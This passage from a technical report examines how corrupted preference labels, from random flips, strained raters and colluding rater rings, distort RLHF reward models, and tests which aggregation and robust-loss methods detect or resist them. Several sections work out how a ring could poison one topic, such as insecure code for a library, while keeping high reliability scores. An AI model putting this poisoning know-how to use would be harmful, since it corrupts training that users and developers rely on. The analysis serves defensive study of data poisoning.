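Random flips multiply the distance from a tie by $1-2e$. If $e$ is below one half, the better answer stays ahead, and a developer who knew $e$ could in principle undo the shrinkage, which is how corrected training losses work. If $e$ is above one half, the factor is negative and the preference reverses. The table applies the formula to two answers whose true scores differ by 2 and converts the result back into a score gap with the Bradley-Terry model.

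| Share of labels flipped | Labels favouring the better answer | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 1% | 87% | 1.93 |
| 20% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 67% | 37% | −0.52 |

Real reward models behave roughly like this. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public preference dataset with 0% to 50% of the labels randomly swapped. The average score gap between winning and losing answers halved with about 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger. The formula gives a halving point of 20% to 25% for gaps of up to 2, between the two measured values. The smaller model still picked the right answer more than 61% of the time with 30% of labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%.

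But as the signal shrinks, other influences can also affect scores more. Wu found that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Random errors don't themselves push a model towards long answers, but they weaken whatever was limiting that tendency.

Suppose 1,000 labels are wrong in a dataset of 100,000 pairs, a flip rate of 1%. Spread evenly, those errors would reduce a gap of 2 to 1.93, a change too small to notice. But if all 1,000 fall within a topic that has only 1,500 pairs, the flip rate there is 67%, and the model learns to prefer the worse answer on that topic. Any number of wrong labels above 750 would have this effect. On a test set with the same mix of topics, only 1.5% of the pairs would come from this topic, so getting them all wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

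To do this, a ring would need access to enough of the pairs. If one rater judges each pair and the platform assigns raters at random, a ring with 20% of the pool gets about 300 of the 1,500 pairs, and the better answers still win. If the ring can choose its tasks, it can take 1,000 pairs, which is enough. Specialist topics may be more exposed, because few people are qualified to judge them. If only twelve accounts had access to a topic and shared the pairs equally, a ring of eight would get that many. With five-rater panels, the ring would need 3,000 votes, three on each of 1,000 panels, which is still only 0.6% of the 500,000 votes in the dataset.

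The reversal also depends on whether the reward model can distinguish the topic from everything else. If pairs about one software library look just like pairs about every other library, the correct labels on the others will pull the scores back. Concentrated errors are also sometimes harmless. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which flips became more common as some irrelevant feature of a pair increased. When the features followed a bell curve, the learned preference still pointed in the right direction, as it did under random flips, but skewed features did not give the same protection. Real text is probably more like the skewed case, since most pairs don't mention a given library at all.

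The closeness of the affected pairs also matters. In two further tests, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the widest score gaps in one and the narrowest in the other. Errors on the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while errors on the close ones nearly destroyed it. This is surprising, because reversing a close call seems less harmful than reversing an obvious one. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. If that is right, a ring has two reasons to concentrate on contested pairs, because it needs fewer votes to win them and each win does more damage. But 30% of an entire dataset is far more than most rings could reach, and it isn't clear that the finding holds for smaller amounts.

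### Shared working conditions

If strain does make raters favour comforting answers, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, it would push a model in one direction even if no raters colluded. In their simplest model, the average preference moves by $f\delta$, where $f$ is the share of labels that raters give under strain and $\delta$ is how much strain changes their chance of choosing the comforting answer. If strain affects 20% of labels and changes that chance by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points, which is the shift from 50% to 53% in their earlier example.

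The shift $f\delta$ is the same size whether the strained raters err independently or together, and collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce it. Correlation makes the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in five groups of 200, where errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. If each rater gives one label, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent raters. A 3-point shift would be too small to distinguish from noise, but the reward model would still be trained on it.

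Ordinary checks might also miss the problem. Developers often test a reward model on preferences they held back from training. If the same strained raters supplied those preferences, a model that had learned their bias would score well.

The public evidence behind this hypothesis comes mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and much less from people who compare answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways the strain could reach preference data. Workers might move between the two kinds of task and carry the strain from one to the other, or the comparisons might themselves involve prompts about abuse or suicide. The first should show up as a delayed effect of earlier assignments, and the second as a drift within a working session as distressing prompts accumulate. If preferences stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions,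 that would seriously weaken the hypothesis.

Because outsiders rarely have the rater records needed to test this directly, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan to audit finished models. They would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to every prompt. They would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much of the answer is validation before it suggests practical help. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be concentrated in answers to distressed users, whereas training for general friendliness should make a model warmer across all prompts.

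The proposed pilot covers three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, and is meant only to check that the measurements work. It could show little more than that, because the AI model GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used at the DPO stage. Even a clear result from a model trained on human ratings could have other explanations, such as a company deliberately making its chatbot warmer. A more convincing test would randomly assign raters to different working conditions and give them the same pairs to judge, though deliberately putting people under strain would need careful ethical review.

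## Estimating each rater's reliability, and how a group distorts the estimate

Majority voting gives every account the same weight, although some raters are far more careful than others. Most preference pairs have no recorded right answer to grade raters against, so several methods estimate each rater's reliability from the votes alone, mostly by looking at who agrees with whom. These methods work well when raters' errors are independent, but when a group of accounts copies its answers, some of the methods can rate the copiers as the best in the pool.

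### The Dawid-Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. Their model assumes that every item has a true label, which nobody observes, and that every rater has fixed error rates. A table for each rater lists how likely that rater is to give each label, depending on the true one. Huang and colleagues apply the model to RLHF data and use three-by-three tables because a rater can prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie. These tables can capture habits as well as accuracy, such as a tendency to avoid choosing between the two answers.

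The model gives the votes on pair $i$ this probability:

$$P(\text{votes on pair } i) = \sum_{t} \mu_t \prod_{j \in A_i} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $t$ runs over the possible true labels, and $\mu_t$ is the share of pairs whose true label is $t$. $A_i$ is the panel that judged pair $i$, $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s vote on that pair, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the entry in rater $j$'s table for voting $y$ when the true label is $t$.

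The formula multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent. If three accounts always submit the same vote, they supply one piece of evidence, but the formula counts it three times.

At the start, nobody knows either the true labels or the error rates, though each would be easy to work out from the other. The usual solution, called expectation-maximization, alternates between them:

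1. Guess the labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often their votes match the guessed labels.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters with better scores. This produces a probability for each label, not a firm choice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

If there are two equally common labels and each rater is equally accurate on both, then in step 3 a vote from a rater with accuracy $a$ multiplies the odds of the label it supports by $a/(1-a)$. A rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, while two raters who are each right 70% of the time multiply them by about 5.4 together, so the more accurate rater outvotes the pair. Each round makes the recorded votes at least as probable as before, but the loop can stop at a solution that is better than those close to it and may not be the best overall.

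Estimating each rater's reliability helps when raters err independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre raters, whose errors were independent. With three raters per item, majority voting recovered 85.4% of the labels and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. In another version, where two of the twelve raters were hostile and errors depended on the true label, majority voting recovered 79.4% and Dawid-Skene 88.1%.

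### Three copies against two honest raters

Suppose five accounts judge every pair in a dataset. Two belong to honest raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The other three belong to a ring that tosses one coin for each pair and submits the result from all three accounts.

The ring always has three of the five votes, so its coin toss decides the first guess at every label. In step 2, each copy matches the guessed labels 100% of the time, while each honest rater matches them 50% of the time because the coin toss is unrelated to the answers. Step 3 then gives all the weight to the copies' votes. The labels don't change, so the loop stops after one round with labels no better than chance.

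The loop could also have stopped somewhere better. If it had started from the correct scores, it would have stayed there:

| | Where the loop stops after a majority-vote start | Where it would stay if it started from the correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each copy | 100% | 50% |
| Score of each honest rater | 50% | 90% |
| Typical probability of one pair's votes under the model | 1 in 8 | about 1 in 26 |
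| Labels that are right | 50% | 90% |

The third row shows that the wrong solution fits the data better, so collecting more pairs would not help. Three accounts that tossed separate coins would all match only a quarter of the time. These three match every time, and the best explanation within a model that assumes independence is that they all know the true label. The honest raters agree on 82% of pairs, which is much weaker evidence that they know it.

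If a third honest rater replaces one of the copies, the loop, starting from majority vote, now moves towards the correct scores of 90% for the honest raters and 50% for the two remaining copies. But the solution that scores the copies as perfect still fits slightly better, by a factor of about 1.2 per pair, so an operator who searched more thoroughly for the best fit would end up with worse labels.

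A ring can do damage even when it doesn't choose its answers by coin toss. If one member of the three-account ring reads each pair and is right 90% of the time, and the other two copy that answer, the ring again decides every first guess and gets perfect scores, so the final labels are right 90% of the time. The operator has paid for five votes but received only three independent opinions. A simple majority of those three would have been right 97.2% of the time.

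*Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining labels from many small programs, gives a more extreme case. Five programs always vote alike and are right half the time, while five others make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. The best-fitting model that assumes all ten make independent errors estimates that the five that vote alike are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate, even though the two groups are the same size.

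Correct reliability scores would not fully solve the problem. Suppose an operator knew that two honest raters were each right 95% of the time, and that three copies all submitted the choice of one person who was right 90% of the time. If the honest raters pick the first answer and the copies pick the second, the formula gives $19 \times 19 = 361$ in favour of the first and $9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729$ in favour of the second, so it picks the second with 67% confidence. But the copies express only one person's opinion, so they should contribute a single factor of 9. The odds are then 361 to 9 in favour of the first answer, which is about 98% likely to be right.

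*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a three-rater example in which a formula that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near-certainty, even though it uses each rater's true accuracy. The paper also proves that such errors can persist however large the panel is. In its construction, every rater is better than chance, but sometimes they all choose the wrong answer together. As the panel grows, a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors, while the error rate of a method that uses the correlations approaches zero. The proof requires the correlation between raters to be stronger for one true label than for the other. If it is the same for both, a weighted vote is still the best rule, but the weights have to discount raters who repeat each other.

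To distort the scores in this way, a ring's members must often judge the same pairs. If a platform scattered forty coin-tossing accounts at random among 6,400 raters, each would nearly always judge pairs alongside honest raters, and the loop would correctly score it near 50%. Dawid-Skene is therefore a good defence against spammers who work separately, and it may also handle a ring that cannot choose its tasks. Other researchers model copying between particular raters or prove guarantees that hold despite collusion, but the Dawid-Skene method that Huang and colleagues brought to RLHF keeps the product over raters, which assumes that they err independently.

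### RGPO: more weight where reliable raters agree

Huang and colleagues call their method Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It first runs the loop above and discards every pair whose most probable label is a tie. It then gives each remaining pair a weight in the DPO loss, based on how strongly the reliable raters agree. If $P$ is the share of the reliability-weighted vote that goes to one answer, the weight is

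$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big), \qquad s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

The quantity $s$ is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when the weighted vote is evenly split, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and a pair on which equally reliable raters split three to two has a weight of 0.51.

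In the worked case, the second step would reduce the damage but not eliminate it. If the copies have scores of 1 and the honest raters 0.5, the ring holds three quarters of the weighted vote even when both honest raters oppose it. The response pair then enters training with the ring's label and a weight of 0.59, about two thirds of the weight given to a pair on which all raters agree.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref won 43.7% of the time with ordinary DPO and 46.6% with RGPO. Most results improved, though a few fell slightly with Qwen2.5-7B. The reliability estimates seem to matter more than the weighting. The Arena-Hard win rate was 45.4% with the estimates alone and 42.5% with the weighting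 alone, a little below ordinary DPO.

Part of the gain may come from dropping contested pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote. A simpler filter, which removed the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence, reached 45.2%. Ring members who always agree with each other would make their pairs look less contested, so those pairs would be less likely to be dropped.

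The average reliability score on MultiPref was 0.646. Some raters scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. An operator who dismissed the lowest scorers would therefore lose many newcomers. A ring whose members often voted together could still score well. None of the experiments included coordinated raters, so we don't know how well RGPO works against a real ring.

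### RE-PO: checking raters against the model in training

Most comparisons have only one rater, which leaves Dawid-Skene with no other votes to compare. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model itself as the second opinion. Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training currently gives to a recorded preference, and let $\eta$ be the estimated reliability of the rater who recorded it. The probability that the label is correct is then

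$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training gives the recorded label weight $w$ and the reversed label weight $1-w$. The rater's new reliability score is the average of $w$ over all their labels, and the process repeats as the model changes.

Suppose a rater has a reliability of 0.9 and the model gives the better answer a probability of 88%. A correct label gets $w = 0.99$. A reversed label gets 0.55, so nearly half of its weight favors the better answer. In ordinary DPO, the reversed label would have a larger effect than the correct one.

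Cao and colleagues prove that, with repeated updates, each rater's score converges to their true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem applies only when the model's probabilities already match the true preferences exactly and don't all equal one half, and when the updates use averages over unlimited data. The proof doesn't require different raters' errors to be independent, because it compares one rater at a time with this perfect model.

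A ring can weaken this protection because its labels also train the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrong labels among 1,500 pairs on one topic, the fitted model gives the better answer a probability of only 37%. A correct label from a rater with a reliability of 0.9 then has a weight of 0.84, and a wrong one has 0.94, so the check slightly favours the ring. Cao and colleagues warn of a version of this problem, in which a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust incorrect labels. Starting from a well-trained model helps only on topics where that model already has good judgement.

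The datasets in the main experiments didn't identify raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as the work of one rater. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Mistral-7B's win rate, corrected for length, rose from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5% with RE-PO. In a few other combinations of model and loss, the simpler method of softening every label by the same amount did as well or better. On MultiPref, where each rater could have a separate score, Llama-3-8B improved from 36.7% to 41.1%.

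Some of the labels that RE-PO rated as unlikely to be correct were plainly bad. In one case, the prompt asked for a topic number and nothing else. The preferred answer gave the right number, then invented and answered a long series of further questions, some of them wrongly. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4% that this label was correct.

Cao and colleagues also tested the reliability scores directly by adding known amounts of noise to copies of a dataset. They tried this with one simulated rater and then with two, only one of whom became noisier. The estimates closely followed the true values, but none of the tests included raters who made the same errors.

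### TriTrust: reversing the votes of a hostile rater

A rater who always picks the worse answer is as informative as one who always picks the better one, provided that the operator knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, exploit this with a method called TriTrust. It adds one number for each rater, $\alpha_k$, to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } y_1) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$$

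Training fits the scores and each rater's $\alpha_k$ together. A value near 1 means the rater usually agrees with the scores, a value near 0 means the rater's votes carry little information, and a negative value means training reverses the votes. Raters don't need to judge the same pairs, because all their votes train one reward model.

Only the product of $\alpha_k$ and the score difference affects the fit, so flipping the sign of every score and every $\alpha_k$ leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. The model therefore fits the data equally well whether most raters are honest and a few are hostile, or the reverse. Dawid-Skene has the same ambiguity, since swapping the two true labels and turning every 90% accurate rater into a 10% accurate one leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. Collecting more votes cannot resolve the ambiguity.

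To decide which side to trust, Hosseini and colleagues assume that most raters are reliable. They start with all scores equal and all raters equally trusted, so the first training step follows whichever side has more votes. Raters who agree with the emerging scores then gain trust, which pushes the scores further in the same direction.

They tested this on simulated data, with 200 runs for each mix of four raters. The scores pointed the right way in every run with three reliable raters and one hostile one, and the wrong way in every run with one reliable rater and three hostile ones. A further test covered all 66 possible mixes of ten reliable, random and hostile raters. The method succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones, succeeded in about half when the numbers were equal, and failed when hostile raters outnumbered reliable ones. Random raters had little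 effect on this threshold. The results depended heavily on the starting scores. When these were large random values instead, three reliable raters and one hostile one produced the right direction in only 36% of runs.

In simulated robot tasks with one hostile rater out of four, TriTrust did much better than methods that treat every rater alike or filter out suspicious labels. It succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, roughly twice as often as the best of the other preference-based methods. Hostile raters were sometimes more useful than random ones. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, a policy trained on feedback from two reliable raters, two random raters and one hostile rater earned a reward of 533. Replacing the hostile rater with a third random one lowered the reward to 263.

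The mixes with several hostile raters come closest to a test of coordination, since those raters all pushed in the same direction. But they judged separate pairs and made independent random errors, so none copied another or shared a panel with another. All the raters were simulated, and none of the tasks involved language.

The method also works best against raters who are hostile all the time. When a rater reversed only a quarter or half of their choices at random, their trust score ended near zero or slightly positive, so TriTrust gave their votes little or no weight instead of reversing them. A ring member who answers nearly everything honestly would presumably keep a high trust score.

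### The pattern that independent raters leave

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, take a different route, which can expose a ring as well as score raters. They start from the covariance between each two raters, a measure of how far their votes move together. If we write a vote for the first answer as +1 and for the second as −1, and errors are independent, the covariance between raters $i$ and $j$ is

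$$q_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Here $a_i$ is rater $i$'s accuracy, averaged over the two true labels, and $b$ is the difference between those labels' frequencies.

Each off-diagonal entry is one rater's number times the other's, a structure called rank-one. The diagonal doesn't follow this pattern because it holds each rater's covariance with themselves. The pattern lets an operator measure accuracy without knowing any right answers. Three raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have the numbers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so their covariances are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. From the covariances alone, an operator can compute $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$ and take the square root to recover 0.8 for the first rater. With more raters, the matrix's leading eigenvector gives all the numbers at once, up to a common scale, and these serve as weights in the vote. As with TriTrust, the signs are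 ambiguous until the operator assumes that most raters are better than chance.

A ring breaks the rank-one pattern because its members' votes are correlated for a reason other than the truth. Parisi and colleagues prove that one group following its own target makes the pattern rank-two, which the operator can see as a second large eigenvalue. In the worked case of two honest raters and three copies, the covariance is 0.64 between the honest raters, 1 between any two copies, and 0 between an honest rater and a copy.

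Whether the weights ignore the ring depends on which group is stronger. If the ring's target has nothing to do with the truth, the weights ignore the ring when

$$\sum_{\text{honest}} (2a_i-1)^2 \;>\; \sum_{\text{ring}} (2\xi_j-1)^2$$

where $\xi_j$ is how often member $j$ votes for the ring's target. In the worked case, the honest side adds up to 1.28 and the ring to 3, so the method would give the ring all the weight. Five honest raters would be enough to reverse this, with a total of 3.2. In a large pool facing perfect copies, the ring must stay below about 39% of accounts if honest raters are right 90% of the time, 26% if they are right 80% of the time, and 14% if they are right 70% of the time. Preference judgements are hard, so the lower figures may be the more realistic ones.

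In simulations with 100 raters, Parisi and colleagues found that the spectral method was still almost perfect when the ring made up 20% of the raters, unlike majority voting or the Dawid-Skene loop started from majority vote. With a ring of 33%, that loop sometimes stopped at a poor solution, as in the worked case. Starting it from the spectral estimate instead made it much more robust, but every method failed once the ring was large enough.

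An operator who finds a second large eigenvalue still has to work out what caused it. When Parisi and colleagues applied 33 machine-learning programs to 17 real datasets, the matrix was sometimes far from rank-one even though nobody had planted a ring, for example on financial datasets where many of the programs were barely better than chance. Conversely, a ring that always votes for the worse answer leaves no second pattern, because its votes depend on the truth just as honest ones do. Its members get negative weights, as hostile raters do in TriTrust.

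In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) applied the spectral method to preferences. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters choosing between clips of a simulated walking robot. Most of the raters were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority-vote labels in about 90% of crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger when the raters differed more in skill.

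Chhan and colleagues also tested whether the weights could reveal a minority with a different goal. Out of 15 raters, 11 wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 steps of robot training, the weights separated the two groups. They also separated the groups in a crowd of 150 with a minority of 40, where an automatic clustering method found two groups without the number being set in advance. The minority was about 27% of both crowds, and Chhan and colleagues did not test how large a minority the method could handle. They assume that at least a slim majority shares one goal.

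After 100,000 steps, the two groups had become indistinguishable. The robot could now do both things well, so a clip that showed one done well usually showed the other done well too, and the raters no longer disagreed. The weights can reveal a group only through items where its aim leads it to vote differently from other raters. They also can't be used to distinguish a colluding group from an honest minority like this one.

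The larger obstacle for RLHF is that the method needs raters to judge many of the same pairs. Chhan and colleagues required every rater to answer every query. In MultiPref, any two raters would share only two or three pairs on average under random assignment. In HelpSteer3-Preference, two given raters would have only about a 1% chance of ever judging the same pair. Almost every entry in the covariance matrix would be empty or mostly noise. An operator could fix this by giving many raters the same set of pairs, but would have to pay for many judgements of each pair.

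### A good record spent on a few targets

A group that wants to change the model has no reason to answer at random. Suppose the accounts promoting insecure code for one software library encounter that library in 1% of pairs. If they are right 95% of the time on everything else, their overall accuracy is still about 94%, so they look more reliable than ordinary raters who are right 80% of the time.

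Reliability weighting then gives the ring more power than a simple majority vote would. At 94% accuracy, two ring members contribute odds of about 245 to 1, while three honest raters contribute 64 to 1. The ring therefore needs only two seats on a panel of five to win a target pair, even if all three honest raters oppose it. With 20% of the accounts in a large pool and random assignment, the ring would hold at least three seats on 5.8% of panels but at least two on 26%. When the ring wins, the loop also counts the ring's wrong votes as correct, so the ring's scores barely fall.

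RE-PO has some protection here, because the model may have learned from other data that insecure code is worse. But a rater's good record weakens this protection too. If the model gives the better answer a probability of 88%, a wrong label from a rater with a reliability of 0.7 gets a weight of 0.24, so training mostly uses the reversed label. With a rater reliability of 0.94, the same label gets a weight of 0.68, and training mostly follows it.

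Scoring raters separately on each topic would make it harder for them to earn trust on one topic and exploit it on another. TriTrust gives each rater a single number, so Hosseini and colleagues suggest trust that varies with context as future work. But each topic's score would rest on fewer labels, and some MultiPref raters labelled too few pairs for even one stable estimate. The operator would also have to divide the topics finely enough to isolate the ring's target, which only the ring knows.

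## Training losses that correct for wrong labels

Scoring raters individually requires knowing who gave each label, and many preference datasets don't record that information. Other methods work without it by changing the training loss so that a certain amount of error does less harm. Some of these methods assume that errors are random, but colluding raters' errors aren't. Others allow any errors up to a fixed number, but colluding raters can stay within that number and still control the labels on a topic.

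### Undoing random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label had the same probability $e$ of flipping, that $e$ is below one half, and that the developer knows it. For one pair, let $L_+$ be the DPO loss on the correct label and $L_-$ the loss on the opposite label. The developer wants to minimize $L_+$ but doesn't know which label is correct. What training can compute is the loss on the recorded label and the loss on its reverse. Averaged over the random flips, these are

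$$A = (1-e)L_+ + e\,L_-, \qquad B = (1-e)L_- + e\,L_+$$

Multiplying $A$ by $1-e$, multiplying $B$ by $e$ and subtracting makes $L_-$ cancel:

$$(1-e)A - eB = \big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]L_+ = (1-2e)\,L_+$$

Dividing by $1-2e$ gives the loss for robust DPO (rDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{recorded label}) - e\,\mathcal{L}(\text{reversed label})}{1-2e}$$

The loss is unbiased, meaning on average it equals the loss clean labels would give. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other. This makes the model less confident about every pair but doesn't remove the bias.

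The correction adds $e/(1-2e)$ to the weight of every pair, so a flipped label pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than it would in ordinary DPO. Correct labels get the same extra push, and because they outnumber flipped ones, the average push is in the right direction. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove, for a simplified class of models, that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data as DPO does with clean labels, or 1.2 times as much at a flip rate of 5% and 25 times as much at 40%.

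rDPO works well when label flips are truly random. In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs to train a small language model to write positive film reviews, after flipping each label with a probability of 40%. The average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. The same correction works for reward models.

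Now suppose that on one topic every honest rater prefers the same answer, but a ring has flipped 60% of the labels. If a share $q$ of the recorded labels favors the better answer, rDPO trains the model as though the share were $(q-e)/(1-2e)$. With an assumed flip rate of 5%, this gives:

| What happened to the labels | Recorded share for the better answer | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% flipped at random | 95% | 100% |
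| None flipped | 100% | 106% |
| A ring flipped 60% | 40% | 39% |

On the ring's topic, the correction makes things slightly worse. It multiplies the label share's distance from 50% by $1/(1-2e)$, so for any $e$ below one half it strengthens whichever side already has more labels. The 106% in the middle row is a smaller problem. No finite score gap fits a share above 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, until something else stops the training.

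A better estimate of $e$ wouldn't help. If the topic has 1,500 pairs in a dataset of 100,000, the ring has flipped 900 labels, or 0.9% of the total. Correcting with that exact rate would change the topic's 40% to 39.8%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $e$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out labels. That still produces one rate for the whole dataset, and held-out accuracy is an imprecise guide to it, since swapping 10% of labels at random in the experiments by Wu described earlier lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

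rDPO fails here because the flips depend on the topic, not because the ring's members act together. The derivation above doesn't assume that raters' errors are independent, so if a ring's members copied each other but reversed labels equally often on every kind of pair, the loss would still be unbiased, though noisier. A paid ring that guesses on whatever tasks the platform assigns comes close to this case, but a ring that targets particular topics does not.

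### Letting the flip rate vary

An obvious repair is to give each pair its own flip rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this in *When Human Preferences Flip*. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded preference and $\varepsilon_i$ is the chance that the label on pair $i$ flipped, their loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p)\big]$$

A small logistic model estimates the flip rate $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable they are under the language model, and the scores the language model gives them. Training alternates between this flip model and the language model. When the estimated flip rate is above one half, the loss pushes the language model towards the opposite of the recorded label, which is the correction needed on the ring's topic.

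Xu and colleagues prove that, if the flip rates are correct, their loss leads to the same model as clean data would. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly to the correct rates if the language model's preferences are already accurate. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion, so neither guarantees that training the two models together will work.

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues used a simulated flip model to decide which labels to reverse. It reversed the label of every pair whose features gave it a high enough flip probability, so the errors fell on particular kinds of pair. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly:

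| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Xu and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO did worse than chance, although it had worked adequately with the same rate of random flips in the film-review experiment. The two experiments used different models and measures, but the theory predicts this contrast.

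The test was favorable to the new loss because the flips followed the kind of features it was built to use. Xu and colleagues made the test somewhat harder by giving their flip model only the answers' lengths. None of the features identifies a topic, so the flip model would probably miss a ring of raters that targeted one software library.

Adding the topic as a feature would also make it hard to tell flipped labels from real preferences. If 40% of the labels on a topic favor an answer, perhaps everyone prefers that answer and a ring flipped 60% of the labels, or perhaps only 40% of people prefer it and nobody flipped anything. The loss has the same value in both cases, so more labels from the same raters can't show which is true. The method normally avoids this ambiguity by assuming that a few features explain flips in the same way across the whole dataset, but that assumption no longer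 holds if the flip rate can vary freely by topic.

Xu and colleagues also rely on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. They train the language model for a while before using its preferences to guide the flip model. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, skipping this warm-up lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%. But where a ring of colluding raters supplies most of a topic's labels, the ring's choices are the general pattern, so the honest labels look like errors.

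### Allowing any errors, but only a few

Other researchers assume only that the number of wrong labels is limited, and nothing about how people choose them. This assumption allows any amount of coordination among colluding raters.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) propose a method called R3M, which gives every pair an error term $\delta_i$ of its own:

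$$P(\text{recorded preference on pair } i) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \delta_i\big)$$

A large $\delta_i$ explains away a label that the scores contradict. Training charges a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for doing so, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which keeps most of the error terms at zero. For given scores, the best value is

$$\delta_i = \max\Big\{\log\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\big) - \big[r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big],\; 0\Big\}$$

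Substituting this back into the loss shows that no pair can have a weight above $\lambda$. In the earlier example, where the model scores the better answer 2 points higher, $\lambda = 0.3$ would cut a reversed label's weight from 0.88 to 0.3 and leave a correct label's weight at 0.12.

Bukharin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared error in the fitted score gaps. If $s$ of the $n$ labels are wrong, for whatever reason, the limit has one part proportional to $s/n$ and another that shrinks as the dataset grows. The error therefore approaches zero if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The theorem shows that a small share of wrong labels can do only limited damage on average, but it doesn't show that the error terms provide this protection. It sets the penalty so high that every $\delta_i$ is zero at the optimum, which turns the method back into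 ordinary reward-model training.

The guarantee limits only the average error, so a ring can corrupt one topic without violating it. In the earlier case of 1,000 wrong labels among a topic's 1,500 pairs, the fitted gap went from 2 to −0.52. Across all 100,000 pairs, that adds about 0.1 to the average squared error. The theorem's constants allow at least 2.5 for that many wrong labels, so the guarantee holds easily even though the model prefers the worse answer throughout the topic. R3M's cap on weights doesn't prevent this, because once the scores follow the ring, the honest labels look wrong, as with RE-PO.

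R3M usually helped a little in experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on labels with several kinds of error, including one in which they flipped the labels on the pairs with the clearest winners. With about an eighth of the labels flipped this way, ordinary training gave one robot 75% of the average reward it would have earned with perfect feedback, and R3M gave it 82%. With a quarter flipped, both methods largely failed, giving the same robot 21% and 26%.

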